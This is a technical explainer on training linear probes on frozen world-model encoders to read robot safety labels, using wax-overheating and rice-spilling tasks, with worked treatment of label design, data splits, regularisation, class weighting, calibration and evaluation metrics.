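# Linear probes for reading safety labels from the frozen encoder of a world model

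## What a linear probe on a world model's encoder is for

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. The network itself stays unchanged during this training. Researchers have used probes on image classifiers and language models for about ten years. Roboticists now use them on world models, the learned models with which a robot predicts the results of its actions, often to look for information about safety. A robot that uses a world model to check its actions can avoid only the hazards that the model's vectors encode, and ordinary training does not guarantee that they will encode the heat of a pan or the contents of a bottle. Training a probe to tell safe from unsafe is an easy way to check for this information before anyone builds a controller on the model. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025),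 in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, made this check for a robot arm that had to keep a pan of wax from overheating.

### The parts of a world model

A world model's encoder maps each observation, such as a camera image, to a vector called the embedding. The model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In some designs the latent state is just the embedding, or the last few embeddings; in others it also includes a memory of everything the robot has observed so far.

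Dreamer is the standard example of a model with memory. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third generation, which learned more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. At each time step Dreamer updates a recurrent state h from its own previous value, the previous representation z and the last action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). The encoder then combines h_t with the new image to produce z_t, and the pair (h_t, z_t) is the latent state. A separate dynamics predictor estimates z_t from h_t alone, without the image. This lets the model run ahead of the camera: it feeds its own estimate back in with the next planned action, over and over, and the resulting sequence of latent states is a rollout. During training a decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, which pushes the model to keep whatever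 the image showed, and further outputs predict the reward and whether the episode goes on. (Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, present as a more accurate successor, has followed since; Kim and colleagues built their wax model in the style of the third generation.)

The difference between encoding an image and using memory matters for probing, but Dreamer's equations combine the two in one step. *FOCUS*, a world model for robotic manipulation with the same kind of recurrent core, writes them separately. The embedding e_t = f(x_t) depends only on the image x_t, and the next latent state depends on the previous latent state, the action and the new embedding. Kim and colleagues fit their linear probe to embeddings, so the probe does not measure what the recurrent part of the model stores.

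The other design starts from a pretrained image encoder. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and keeps it frozen during both training and use of the world model. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and outputs a vector for each one. A transformer takes a short window of past patch vectors and actions and predicts the patch vectors of the next frame. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and DINOv2's output for that frame. Training uses no reward, and the decoder is optional, for visualising predictions. To plan, the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final embedding is close to the embedding of a goal image.

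Neither training objective includes safety. Dreamer's encoder learns to keep information that helps reconstruct the image and predict the reward, and a few pixels of melting wax contribute very little to either. DINO-WM's encoder was trained on images unrelated to the robot's task. It may well encode spilled rice, since general vision networks capture a lot of visual detail, but that needs to be tested.

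### Why safety comes as a label

Classical safe control starts with a state that an engineer has defined, typically positions and speeds, and a formula for the states to avoid. This works well for collisions, where the robot is unsafe when two bodies are closer than a set distance. Spilling is harder to define this way, because a formula would need the fill level, the shape of the bottle's lip, the friction between grains and the position of each grain, and the robot measures none of them. The formula for overheating is simple, temperature above a limit, but a robot with only a colour camera can't measure temperature.

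Engineers therefore define many such constraints through examples. They collect observations or attempts, use a stated rule to give each one a binary safety label (safe or unsafe), and train a classifier to predict the labels. Most of the appeal is that the rule can use information the robot won't have during operation, such as readings from an extra sensor or a person's count of grains afterwards. But this also means that the robot's camera may record nothing that corresponds to the label, even when the rule is clear to the people applying it, and this is the problem that probes address.

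Such labels feed a latent safety filter, a controller that checks a proposed action from the latent state and replaces it with a fallback when the action looks unsafe. The filter usually leaves the robot's ordinary policy alone until the check fails, then switches entirely to the fallback (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*).

### Wax and rice

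Kim and colleagues chose their two hardware tasks so that they could control how much the robot's sensors reveal about the label.

In the wax task, a Franka Research 3 arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm can move only up and down, so it can prevent overheating only by lifting the pan. Human operators steered the arm through 180 trajectories while an ordinary colour (RGB) camera and a wrist-mounted infrared camera recorded. The infrared images cover a range from 57 to 77 °C, and a frame counts as unsafe when the average temperature of the wax exceeds 72 °C. (The first version of the paper swaps 72 and 77, which would put the limit above the camera's range.) The colour camera gives some evidence of overheating, since wax that has crossed the limit has usually begun to melt somewhere in the pan, but melting is a late and imprecise sign of temperature. The task thus produces what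 Kim and colleagues call an estimation gap, in which the available observations do not reveal whether the system is currently unsafe.

One world model was trained on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images together. The label also comes from the infrared camera, so the second model's input more or less contains the label. Its probe result is best read as a ceiling, since it measures how well the method works when the information is certainly present.

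In the rice task, the hidden variable is instead the contents of an opaque bottle. A robot arm tilts the bottle, which may or may not contain rice, and an attempt is unsafe if more than five grains visibly spill. Kim and colleagues recorded 650 trajectories, half of them with an empty bottle. A colour camera shows spilled grains clearly, but before the first grain falls, a full bottle and an empty one look the same, and the same tilt is a failure with the full bottle and harmless with the empty one. This is a prediction gap, in which a failure is visible once it happens but can't be reliably forecast from the images. The richer model in this task adds touch data from GelSight sensors, which record how a soft pad deforms under the grip, because a loaded bottle presses on the pad differently from an empty one. The world model follows the DINO-WM design, with the newer DINOv3 as image encoder.

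### The probe and its origin

Take an embedding e with d entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

logit = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_d e_d + b

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−logit)), turns this number into a probability that the label is "unsafe". Geometrically, the probe places one flat boundary through the embedding space. If the fit is good, one side contains mostly safe examples and the other mostly unsafe ones. Training adjusts only the weights and the constant, using a binary cross-entropy loss.

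The name comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which attached such classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of images and a probe on one of the last blocks misclassified 31%, with the error falling almost without interruption in between. The practice is slightly older, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method in language research, traces it to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties they could recover. *ContactGuard* (2026) still uses the method, fitting a linear failure probe to the vectors that a frozen encoder and predictor produce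 for the moments just after a gripper should have closed.

The encoder is frozen so that the probe measures what the embeddings already contain. If the probe's errors could adjust the encoder, the encoder would learn to separate safe from unsafe, and a good result would show only that the network can learn the label when trained to. Alain and Bengio therefore prevent the probe's training signal from reaching the network.

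Freezing the encoder prevents the probe's training from changing it, but doesn't undo the effects of earlier training. Kim and colleagues trained their wax model together with a safety classifier, whose loss updated the whole model, including the encoder. The encoder had therefore learned from safety labels before they froze it, so a good probe result would not show that image reconstruction alone preserves temperature. A poor result would be more informative than one from an encoder trained without safety labels, because this encoder had the chance to learn from them.

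There are two reasons to keep the probe linear. First, fitting a linear classifier with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a bad local solution and a poor score is not the result of an unlucky run. Second, a large network trained on the embeddings could do a good deal of computation of its own, or memorise its training examples, and its success would then depend as much on the probe as on the encoder.

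Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues against preferring simple probes. They argue that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds, because a weak probe misses information that is there. This is correct about information, but it conflicts with the case for linear probes only if both sides use the score for the same purpose, which they often don't.

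### Three questions behind one score

People tend to treat a probe score as the answer to three questions at once: whether the label can be determined from the observation, whether it can be decoded linearly from the embedding, and whether the model, or a controller built on it, uses that information.

What the observation reveals depends on the sensor and the scene, and no encoder can improve on it. Alain and Bengio put this in terms of the data processing inequality. Write Y for the label, O for the observation and E for an embedding computed from O alone. Then

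I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; O)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. It follows that a good probe result on fresh data settles the matter in the observation's favour: the information reached the embedding, so the image must have contained it. A poor result settles much less. Perhaps the wax looks the same at 65 °C and at 75 °C. Perhaps it looks different and the encoder dropped the difference, or kept it in a form that no flat boundary can separate. And "the observation" here means a single frame. A pan that has stood on the hotplate for several minutes may look exactly like one that has just arrived, and a model with memory could tell them apart where an embedding of one image cannot.

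A linear probe measures how easily a simple classifier can read a label from the encoder's vectors, which is different from how much information the vectors contain. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the same picture. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, each layer of their ResNet can only lose information about the image, yet their probes improved with depth because the later layers arrange what is left so that a simple classifier can use it. Readability is a sensible thing to measure for a safety filter because the filter also relies on a small classifier that works from the model's vectors. The match is not exact, since the safety classifier in Kim and colleagues' wax model has two layers and could in principle pick up a pattern that a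 linear probe misses.

A linear probe that finds "overheated" in an embedding shows that some weighted sum of the embedding's components recovers that label, but not that the encoder is organised around temperature. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) contrasts two kinds of encoder. In one, the quantities of interest account for most of the variation in the embedding, which is close to a linear function of them. In the other, the embedding is a complicated, nonlinear mix of features, but some weighted sum still recovers the same quantities. A linear probe scores well on both, and only the reverse test, which tries to predict the embedding from the quantities, can distinguish them.

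A probe provides the least evidence about whether the model uses the property being probed. Belinkov calls the gap between probe and model a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the two separately, so a probe's success reveals a correlation between the vectors and a property without showing that the property plays any part in what the model does. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working variants of a world model on a task in which a robot has to push a block into place. Linear probes recovered the physical state about equally well from all four, explaining 89 or 90% of its variance, while the controllers' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. Those probes predicted continuous quantities such as position, and the result may not carry over to the same degree to a safe/unsafe label. *PhyLatent* (2026), which also probes a frozen encoder, similarly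 distinguishes how well the physical state can be decoded from how well the geometry of the vectors serves planning, though it treats the two as related. For example, a planner in the style of DINO-WM chooses actions by the distance between whole embeddings, and a difference that a probe can detect with fitted weights may hardly change that distance.

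## Setting up and fitting the probe

Before fitting a probe, a researcher has to choose a label, a vector to predict it from and a method for holding out data. These choices determine what the final score measures, and careful fitting cannot make up for a bad choice.

### The label

In the wax task, Kim and colleagues take the label from a second sensor, the infrared camera, and set the limit at an average temperature of 72 °C. A pan with one scorching spot and cool wax around it therefore counts as safe. A simulated companion task, in which a small vehicle drives over a hot plate, needs no extra sensor because the simulator tracks the vehicle's heat as a value between 0 and 1. The vehicle is labeled unsafe when this value is above 0.8.

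Wax at 71.9 °C and wax at 72.1 °C get opposite labels but look the same to a colour camera, so frames near the threshold lower the probe's accuracy however good the encoder is. If the operators spent much of the recording near the threshold, even the best possible score is low. Removing the frames in a band around the threshold would raise the score, but the probe would then be tested on an easier task than a safety filter has to perform.

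A simulator can also record contacts. "Safe" then means that no contact has happened yet, so a ball rolling fast towards a wall is safe until it hits, by which time it is too late to brake. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) therefore marks an action in its simulated maze as a hazard if the ball touches something during the action or during the braking that follows. This label depends on the brake as well as the maze, since a stronger brake would make more actions safe.

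For many tasks, the only label available is the outcome of a whole attempt, such as the grain count after a pour. *ContactGuard* labels each grasp by whether it succeeded, so a gripper that closes on air and damages nothing counts as a failure. A probe that works on single frames also needs a rule for which frames of a failed attempt to label as bad. *FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels every step with the outcome of its attempt. This is simple, but a failed attempt and a successful one may have identical first frames, and no probe can do better than the base rate on such frames.

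In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of labelling the steps of a failed attempt. They counted all steps of successful attempts as safe, and w is a chosen number of steps before the failure.

| Scheme | Early steps | Last w steps before the failure | Steps after the failure |
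|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Pre-onset | unsafe | unsafe | left out |
| Onset | safe | unsafe | left out |
| Post-onset | safe | unsafe | unsafe |

They expected that a probe trained on the aftermath of failures would learn to recognise failed attempts but be of little use for warning. The pre-onset scheme did give the best early detection on LIBERO-X, their larger simulated benchmark. Their probe is a small recurrent network on the vectors of a robot policy, so the size of the effect may differ for a linear probe on a world model. The moment of failure is also a judgement, made by the language model Gemini, which labelled each video with the earliest visible mistake or, failing that, the point where a human operator would have taken over.

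A probe trained on outcome labels could also score well by picking up anything in the vector that changes with elapsed time. A successful attempt usually ends when the task is done, while a failed one runs on until someone stops it, so late steps come mostly from failures. Pei and colleagues removed this cue by cutting all attempts at a task to a length they all reached, between 78 and 183 steps depending on the task.

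The label can describe the present or the future, and a single frame can get a different mark for each. When a full bottle has tilted and nothing has fallen yet, the present label is "safe" and the future label is "unsafe". A future label also depends on what the robot does next. If z is the vector and a the action that follows, then

P(unsafe later | z) = Σₐ P(a | z) · P(unsafe later | z, a)

The first factor on the right describes how the operators controlled the arm. Suppose a pan at 70 °C will overheat if it stays on the hotplate but not if the arm lifts it. If the operators lift it in 80% of such cases, the correct probability of overheating for this frame is 0.2. If they lift it in half of them, it is 0.5, even though the encoder and the wax are the same. A probe that predicts future labels from a single embedding therefore measures the operators' habits along with the hazard, and its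 result may not hold under another policy. To separate the two, the probe needs as input either the planned action or a latent state that the world model has predicted from that action.

### The vector

A probe on the embedding of a single frame tests only the encoder, while a probe on the latent state also tests the model's memory. In the wax model, the latent state has 544 entries, 512 from a recurrent part and 32 from a random part. The embedding is the right vector for testing whether the camera and encoder deliver the safety information. The latent state is better for testing what information the filter receives, because the filter's failure classifier takes it as input. The random part is drawn anew each time, so it is cleaner to use its mean than a sample.

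A probe can also take its vector from deeper in the model. Pei and colleagues fitted the same small nonlinear readout at several depths of a frozen world model and measured how well it ranked failed attempts above successful ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The readout scored 83.1 on the vectors entering the predictor, 82.4 on those halfway through it and 85.7 on those at its end. Most of the information about failure was therefore present before the predictor ran, which a probe on the predictor's output alone would not have shown.

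For the rice task, the encoder produces 196 patch vectors of 384 entries each, which have to be combined into one vector for the probe. Joining them end to end would give a linear probe 75,264 weights to fit, far more than a few hundred attempts can support. Two common alternatives are to average the patch vectors or to use the class token, an extra vector that the network computes as a summary of the whole image. Both give a single vector of 384 entries.

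Averaging over patches makes small hazards harder to detect. Suppose a few spilled grains change one patch out of 196 and shift its probe score by a, while the scores of all patches vary independently from image to image with standard deviation s. The signal-to-noise ratio for that patch alone is a/s. Averaging reduces the shift to a/196 but the noise only to s/14, so the ratio falls to a/(14s). Neighbouring patches usually vary together, so averaging removes less noise and the ratio falls further.

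Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had the same problem when they used linear probes on language models to detect requests for help with biological weapons. A probe on the average over all words of a prompt did worse on long prompts, in which the dangerous part may be a small fraction of the text. They trained on averages but applied the probe to each position separately, smoothed the scores along the text and kept the highest. An image probe could similarly score every patch and keep the highest logit. This is only an analogy, though, and image encoders already mix information between patches, so a spill may leave traces in many of them. The class token avoids averaging, but the network learned to compute it from images unrelated to rice. Probes are quick to fit, so patch scores, the patch average and the class token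 can all be compared on validation data.

The vectors from several cameras or sensors can be averaged or joined. *ContactGuard* averages the class tokens of three cameras, which keeps the vector at 384 entries however many cameras there are. Podolinsky and colleagues average within each input stream and then join the scene camera, the wrist camera and the instruction into one vector of 6,144 entries. Joining lets the probe weight each stream separately but requires more weights. Adding a sensor can lower the score because the probe has more weights to estimate from the same data, even though the vector contains no less information. In the hot-plate simulation, Kim and colleagues measured an information score (1 is perfect prediction) of 0.909 with infrared alone and 0.903 with infrared and colour together. On the real wax, adding the colour camera raised the score from 0.801 to 0.853.

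### The split

All frames from one recording have to go into the same part of the data split. The wax recordings show a pan warming slowly, so even after thinning to three frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical and nearly always have the same label. If a researcher shuffles all the frames and holds out a tenth for testing, most test frames will have a near-copy in the training set from a third of a second away. The probe can then score well by matching frames to recordings it has seen, and the score doesn't show whether the probe would work on a new recording.

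The trajectories should also be new to the world model, because an encoder may represent images from its own training more distinctly than new ones. This is a greater concern for the wax model, because its encoder was trained partly on safety labels and may have partly memorised the labels of its training frames. Kim and colleagues collected new trajectories for the probe and split them 80/10/10 into training, calibration and test data. They collected 4,000 from the simulation (3,200/400/400) and 40 from the real wax (32/4/4).

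Four test trajectories are very few, even if they contain hundreds of frames. When frames within a trajectory resemble each other with correlation ρ, k trajectories of m frames carry about as much information as

k·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. As an illustration, take 4 trajectories of 60 frames and a correlation of 0.5. The 240 frames are then worth about 8. One trajectory with unusual lighting could move the result considerably, and four trajectories might by bad luck contain hardly any overheating.

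Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. Pei and colleagues divided 350 attempts into five groups without splitting any attempt across groups. They trained five times, leaving out a different group each time, so every attempt was scored by a readout that had not been trained on it. The same procedure would let all 40 wax trajectories serve as test data. Each group should contain both safe and unsafe cases.

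Splitting by trajectory still leaves the same table, bottle and lighting in the training and test sets, so it measures how well the probe handles new runs in a familiar setting. Whether that is enough depends on where the robot will work. Podolinsky and colleagues held out entire skills, such as pressing a button, as well as individual episodes. Their early-detection score was 67.8 out of 100 on new episodes of familiar skills and 39.0 on skills absent from training.

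When comparing encoders, the split must be the same for all of them. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* uses the same held-out 20% and the same probe definition for all its model variants, so any difference in score must come from the vectors. As a further precaution, Mootz and colleagues generated their last 1,000 episodes, which they used for calibration and testing, only after fixing all models and settings.

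### Fitting the weights

The entries of an embedding can differ in scale by orders of magnitude, particularly when they come from different sensors. Practitioners therefore usually standardise each entry first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation must come from the training data alone, or information about the test set leaks into the fit. Entries that hardly vary are better dropped, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation scales their noise up to the size of the other inputs.

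Write z for the standardised vector, y for the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), s for the logit and p for the probability of "unsafe". In this notation the linear probe is

s = w·z + b, p = 1/(1 + exp(−s))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), so a logit of 0 means even odds and a logit of 2.2 means odds of nine to one. Binary cross-entropy charges the probe

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

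for each example, which is the negative log of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. For an unsafe example this equals log(1 + exp(−s)), whose derivative with respect to s is p − 1. For a safe example it equals log(1 + exp(s)), and the derivative is p. One expression covers both cases:

∂L/∂s = p − y

Since s = w·z + b, the chain rule gives a gradient of (p − y)z for the weights and p − y for the constant. Each example therefore moves the weights along its own vector z, in proportion to the probe's current error on that example, p − y.

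Four examples with two entries each are enough to illustrate a training step. One example is unsafe and three are safe. All weights start at zero, so the probe gives every example a probability of 0.5 and the average loss is log 2, or 0.693.

| z | y | p − y | (p − y)z | New logit | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | (−1, −0.5) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.0 | 0.50 |
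| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| (−2, −1) | 0 | 0.5 | (−1, −0.5) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The average of the fourth column is (−0.5, −0.25), and the average of the third is 0.25. These averages are the gradient, and gradient descent with a step size of 1 subtracts them from the current values. The new weights are (0.5, 0.25) and the new constant is −0.25. The last two columns are computed from these new values, and the average loss has fallen to 0.42. The constant went down because three of the four examples are safe. The second example will have the most influence on the next step, since its error is still 0.5.

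The second derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is the matrix p(1 − p)zzᵀ. The loss is convex because its curvature along any direction v is p(1 − p)(v·z)², which is never negative. At the minimum, the errors p − y average to zero over the training data, because otherwise changing the constant term would lower the loss further. The average predicted probability of "unsafe" on the training set therefore equals the fraction of examples labelled unsafe, unless the fit uses class weighting.

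### When a perfect fit means nothing

A straight line can separate the unsafe example above from the other three, and separability becomes a problem in high dimensions. The weights (1, 1) with constant −2 give such a line, with an average loss of 0.14. Multiplying the weights and constant by ten gives the same line but lowers the loss to about 0.00001, because the probabilities move towards 0 and 1. Multiplying by a hundred instead lowers it further. There is no best set of weights, and gradient descent keeps making the weight vector longer for as long as it runs.

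With enough dimensions this happens whatever the labels are. Take n points in d dimensions and give each an arbitrary target of +1 or −1. A probe that reaches all the targets exactly has to satisfy n equations

w·zᵢ + b = tᵢ

with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane and so on), these equations always have a solution. The sign of the logit then matches every label. In two dimensions this covers any three points that are not on a line, while four points at the corners of a square already defeat it if opposite corners share a label. Above d + 1 points the guarantee ends, but the danger fades slowly. By a counting theorem of Thomas Cover's, a flat boundary can still realise half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points.

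*ContactGuard* has roughly 250 labelled attempts per task, each represented by a vector with 384 entries. A linear probe on these vectors has 385 parameters (384 weights and a bias). With more parameters than attempts, the probe could fit even random labels perfectly, so its accuracy on the training data is uninformative.

More frames per attempt don't help if each frame inherits its attempt's label. In one experiment, Pei and colleagues trained on 210 attempts, or about 23,000 labelled steps at their task lengths, but those steps cover only 210 outcomes.

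The standard remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds the squared length of the weights to the average loss:

J = average L + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The penalty adds a term λw to the gradient, which pulls every weight towards zero, and a finite best solution exists again. J equals log 2 when all weights and the constant are zero, so the penalty term at the best solution cannot exceed log 2, and ‖w‖ is at most √(2 log 2/λ), or 11.8 for λ = 0.01. The constant is normally left out of the penalty so that the probe can match the base rate. Standardisation matters here too, because an entry measured in large units needs only a small weight and would otherwise be penalised less.

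A penalty keeps the weights finite, but its strength has to be chosen using data, because a probe with too weak a penalty can still fit random labels. *ContactGuard* minimises ½‖w‖² plus the sum of the losses over all attempts, which for 250 attempts corresponds to λ = 0.004. If the 384 entries of the embedding were independent and normally distributed, a weight vector with a squared length of about 17 could give all 250 attempts a logit of 3 on the correct side, even under random labels. The penalty would be about 8.5 and the remaining loss about 12. Their total of 20.5 is far below the loss of 173 with zero weights, so the optimiser would fit the random labels. On new attempts, the probe would produce logits of around 4 with a random sign, and its average loss would be about 1.8, compared with 0.69 for a probe that always outputs 0.5. The entries of a real embedding are correlated, which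 makes random labels harder to fit. *ContactGuard* also tested its probes on 50 separately collected live attempts per task, so its results don't depend on the training fit.

Researchers usually choose the penalty strength λ by trying values over several orders of magnitude and keeping the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation trajectories. If the vectors contain no information about the label, this procedure should select a very strong penalty, and the probe then predicts the base rate. Many neural readouts instead use early stopping, which ends training when the validation loss stops improving. For a linear probe, it is cleaner to run the fit to convergence and regularize only through λ, because the result then does not depend on the step size or the number of passes, and other researchers can reproduce it.

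### Class weights

Unsafe cases are often rare. In the maze data of Mootz and colleagues, 16.8% of the actions are hazards, and the share may be far lower in other settings. A probe fitted without class weights can then give nearly every example a low probability of being unsafe, so it can appear to fail when judged at a threshold of 0.5. A common response is to give the rare class more weight in the loss. *ContactGuard* multiplies each example's loss by N/(2N_c), where N is the number of examples and N_c is the number in its class, so both classes have the same total weight.

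This changes what the output means. Suppose that among examples with a certain vector a fraction η is really unsafe, and that the weights are r₁ for unsafe and r₀ for safe examples. The probability q that minimises the weighted loss

−r₁η log q − r₀(1 − η) log(1 − q)

satisfies

q/(1 − q) = (r₁/r₀) · η/(1 − η)

With balanced weights, r₁/r₀ is the number of safe examples divided by the number of unsafe ones. If 10% of examples are unsafe, that ratio is 9, and the probe's odds are nine times the true odds. An output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.1, and an output of 0.9 to 0.5. The probe's odds would be correct if half of all cases were unsafe.

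The shift is harmless when only the order of the examples matters, because it adds the same constant to every logit. *ContactGuard* is also unaffected, since it chooses its threshold for aborting a grasp on validation data afterwards, and the threshold absorbs the shift. But the output can no longer be used as a probability, which makes its cross-entropy misleading. Suppose 10% of cases are unsafe and the embedding contains no information about the label. An unweighted probe outputs 0.1 every time and has a loss of 0.325, which is the entropy of the label. The weighted probe outputs 0.5 every time and has a loss of 0.693. This higher loss comes entirely from the shift, but it could be misread as showing that the embedding is worse than useless.

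Subtracting log(r₁/r₀) from the constant b corrects for the weighting. For 10% unsafe cases, this value is log 9, or 2.20. The correction is exact if the true log-odds are a linear function of the vector and the penalty has no effect. Otherwise, the weighting also changes the direction of w somewhat, and refitting the constant on unweighted data is safer. For an information score, it is simplest to fit the probe without weights.

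The same arithmetic applies when the share of unsafe cases differs between the laboratory and the place where the probe is used. Half of the bottles in the rice recordings were empty by design. In a kitchen where nine bottles in ten are full, the constant of any probe for the bottle's contents would need to shift accordingly, provided that full and empty bottles otherwise look and feel as they did in the laboratory.

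### Temperature scaling

Even without class weights, a probe with many entries and few attempts tends to be overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the logit s by a single number T, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on the calibration data. The probe's weights don't change. Suppose a probe gives every example a logit of +6 or −6, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.8%, but is right 88% of the time. A temperature of 3 turns the logits into +2 and −2, which lowers the confidence to 88%.

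Kim and colleagues fit their probe with binary cross-entropy and then apply temperature scaling. The plain fit accounts for the base rate, and the temperature corrects overconfidence. Having only the temperature to estimate also helps with the wax, which has just four calibration trajectories, though even that estimate will be rough.

Temperature scaling cannot undo the shift from class weights. A logit of 0 divided by any T is still 0, so an output of 0.5 stays at 0.5 even when the true probability is 0.1. In the example of the uninformative vector, every logit is 0, so no temperature brings the loss below 0.693. Replacing the logit s with αs + β can correct both the scale and the shift, but fitting α and β requires a calibration set with a representative share of unsafe cases, which four trajectories may not provide. With so little data, it is better to calculate the shift from the known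 class weights, correct for it, and then fit only the temperature.

### Why the filter's own classifier is no substitute

It would be convenient to use the output of the filter's own classifier in place of a probe. Often this won't work, because the classifier learned from a different loss. The one in the wax model has an output ℓ that should be positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones, the opposite sign to the probe's. Its hinge loss is

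max(0, δ − ℓ) for a safe frame, max(0, δ + ℓ) for an unsafe frame

and Kim and colleagues average it separately over the two classes before adding the averages. The constant δ is a margin, set to 0.75 in the hot-plate simulation. Once a safe frame has an output above δ, or an unsafe one an output below −δ, its loss is zero and it stops influencing the fit.

Among examples with the same vector, let η′ be the unsafe share after the classes have received equal weight. The average loss for an output between −δ and δ is

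η′(δ + ℓ) + (1 − η′)(δ − ℓ) = δ + (2η′ − 1)ℓ

This is linear in ℓ, so its minimum lies at one end of the range. The best output is −δ when η′ is above one half and +δ when it is below. Frames with balanced risks of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore ideally receive the same output. A trained network's outputs won't match this ideal exactly, but nothing in the loss makes their variation track the probability. Fitting a sigmoid to the outputs afterwards can't restore the distinction between such frames.

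A margin is enough for the filter, which needs a function whose sign marks the failure region so that it can compute which states lead there. The separate averages also make the classifier cautious, because they have the same effect as balanced class weights. If 10% of the frames are unsafe, the ideal classifier changes sign where the true risk is 10%.

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues train a different classifier, using binary cross-entropy. They leave its logits uncalibrated and adjust only the threshold at which the filter intervenes. Its output is meant as a probability, but the classifier is a nonlinear network applied to predicted latent states, so it also measures something different from a linear probe on the encoder's embeddings.

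## Turning the probe's errors into a score

A fitted probe outputs a probability of "unsafe" for every held-out example. Researchers summarise these probabilities in several ways, and which of two probes scores better can depend on the summary used. The choice of summary matters most when unsafe cases are rare, as they usually are in safety data.

### Five scores for one data set

Accuracy is the share of frames the probe labels correctly, where an output above 0.5 counts as unsafe. Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames, 100 of them unsafe. A probe that outputs 0.1 for every frame labels them all safe, so it is right on 900 frames and has an accuracy of 0.90 without using the image.

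In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) looked for grammatical properties such as tense in the word vectors of language models. On Latin, their probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value also gave 65%, and their estimate of the information about these properties was close to zero.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe frames that the probe calls unsafe and the share of safe frames that it calls safe. A constant probe that calls every frame safe scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50, whatever the base rate.

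F1 singles out one class as the positive one. If "unsafe" is positive, TP is the number of unsafe frames that the probe flags, FP the number of safe frames that it flags, and FN the number of unsafe frames that it misses. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

When "unsafe" is the positive class, the F1 formula leaves out the safe frames that the probe labels correctly, so the choice of positive class greatly affects the score. The constant probe, which labels every frame safe, has an F1 of 0 if "unsafe" is the positive class and 0.95 if "safe" is.

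The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, can be computed without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of unsafe frames flagged against the share of safe frames flagged as the threshold moves from 1 down to 0. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe frame gets a higher logit than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

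The information score starts from the label entropy. If a fraction π of the examples is unsafe, this is

H(Y) = −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. For π = 0.1 the entropy is 0.325 nats, which is also the lowest cross-entropy that any constant output can reach. The score is the fraction of this entropy that the probe removes:

score = (H(Y) − cross-entropy) / H(Y)

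The constant probe therefore scores exactly 0.

An informative probe outputs 45% for 100 of the frames, 25% for another 100 and 3.75% for the remaining 800. These probabilities are correct, so the groups contain 45, 25 and 30 unsafe frames. The probe's cross-entropy is 0.1 × 0.688 + 0.1 × 0.562 + 0.8 × 0.160 = 0.253, and its score is (0.325 − 0.253)/0.325, or about 0.22. The table compares this three-level probe with the constant one, with a copy whose odds have been multiplied by nine, the effect of balanced class weights, and with an overconfident probe. The overconfident probe outputs 99.9% for 70 frames, 60 of which are unsafe, and 0.1% for the other 930, 40 of which are unsafe.

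| Probe | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 ("unsafe") | AUC | Cross-entropy | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Three-level | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.253 | 0.22 |
| Three-level, class weights | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.506 | −0.56 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.346 | −0.07 |
| Overconfident, after temperature scaling | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.199 | 0.39 |

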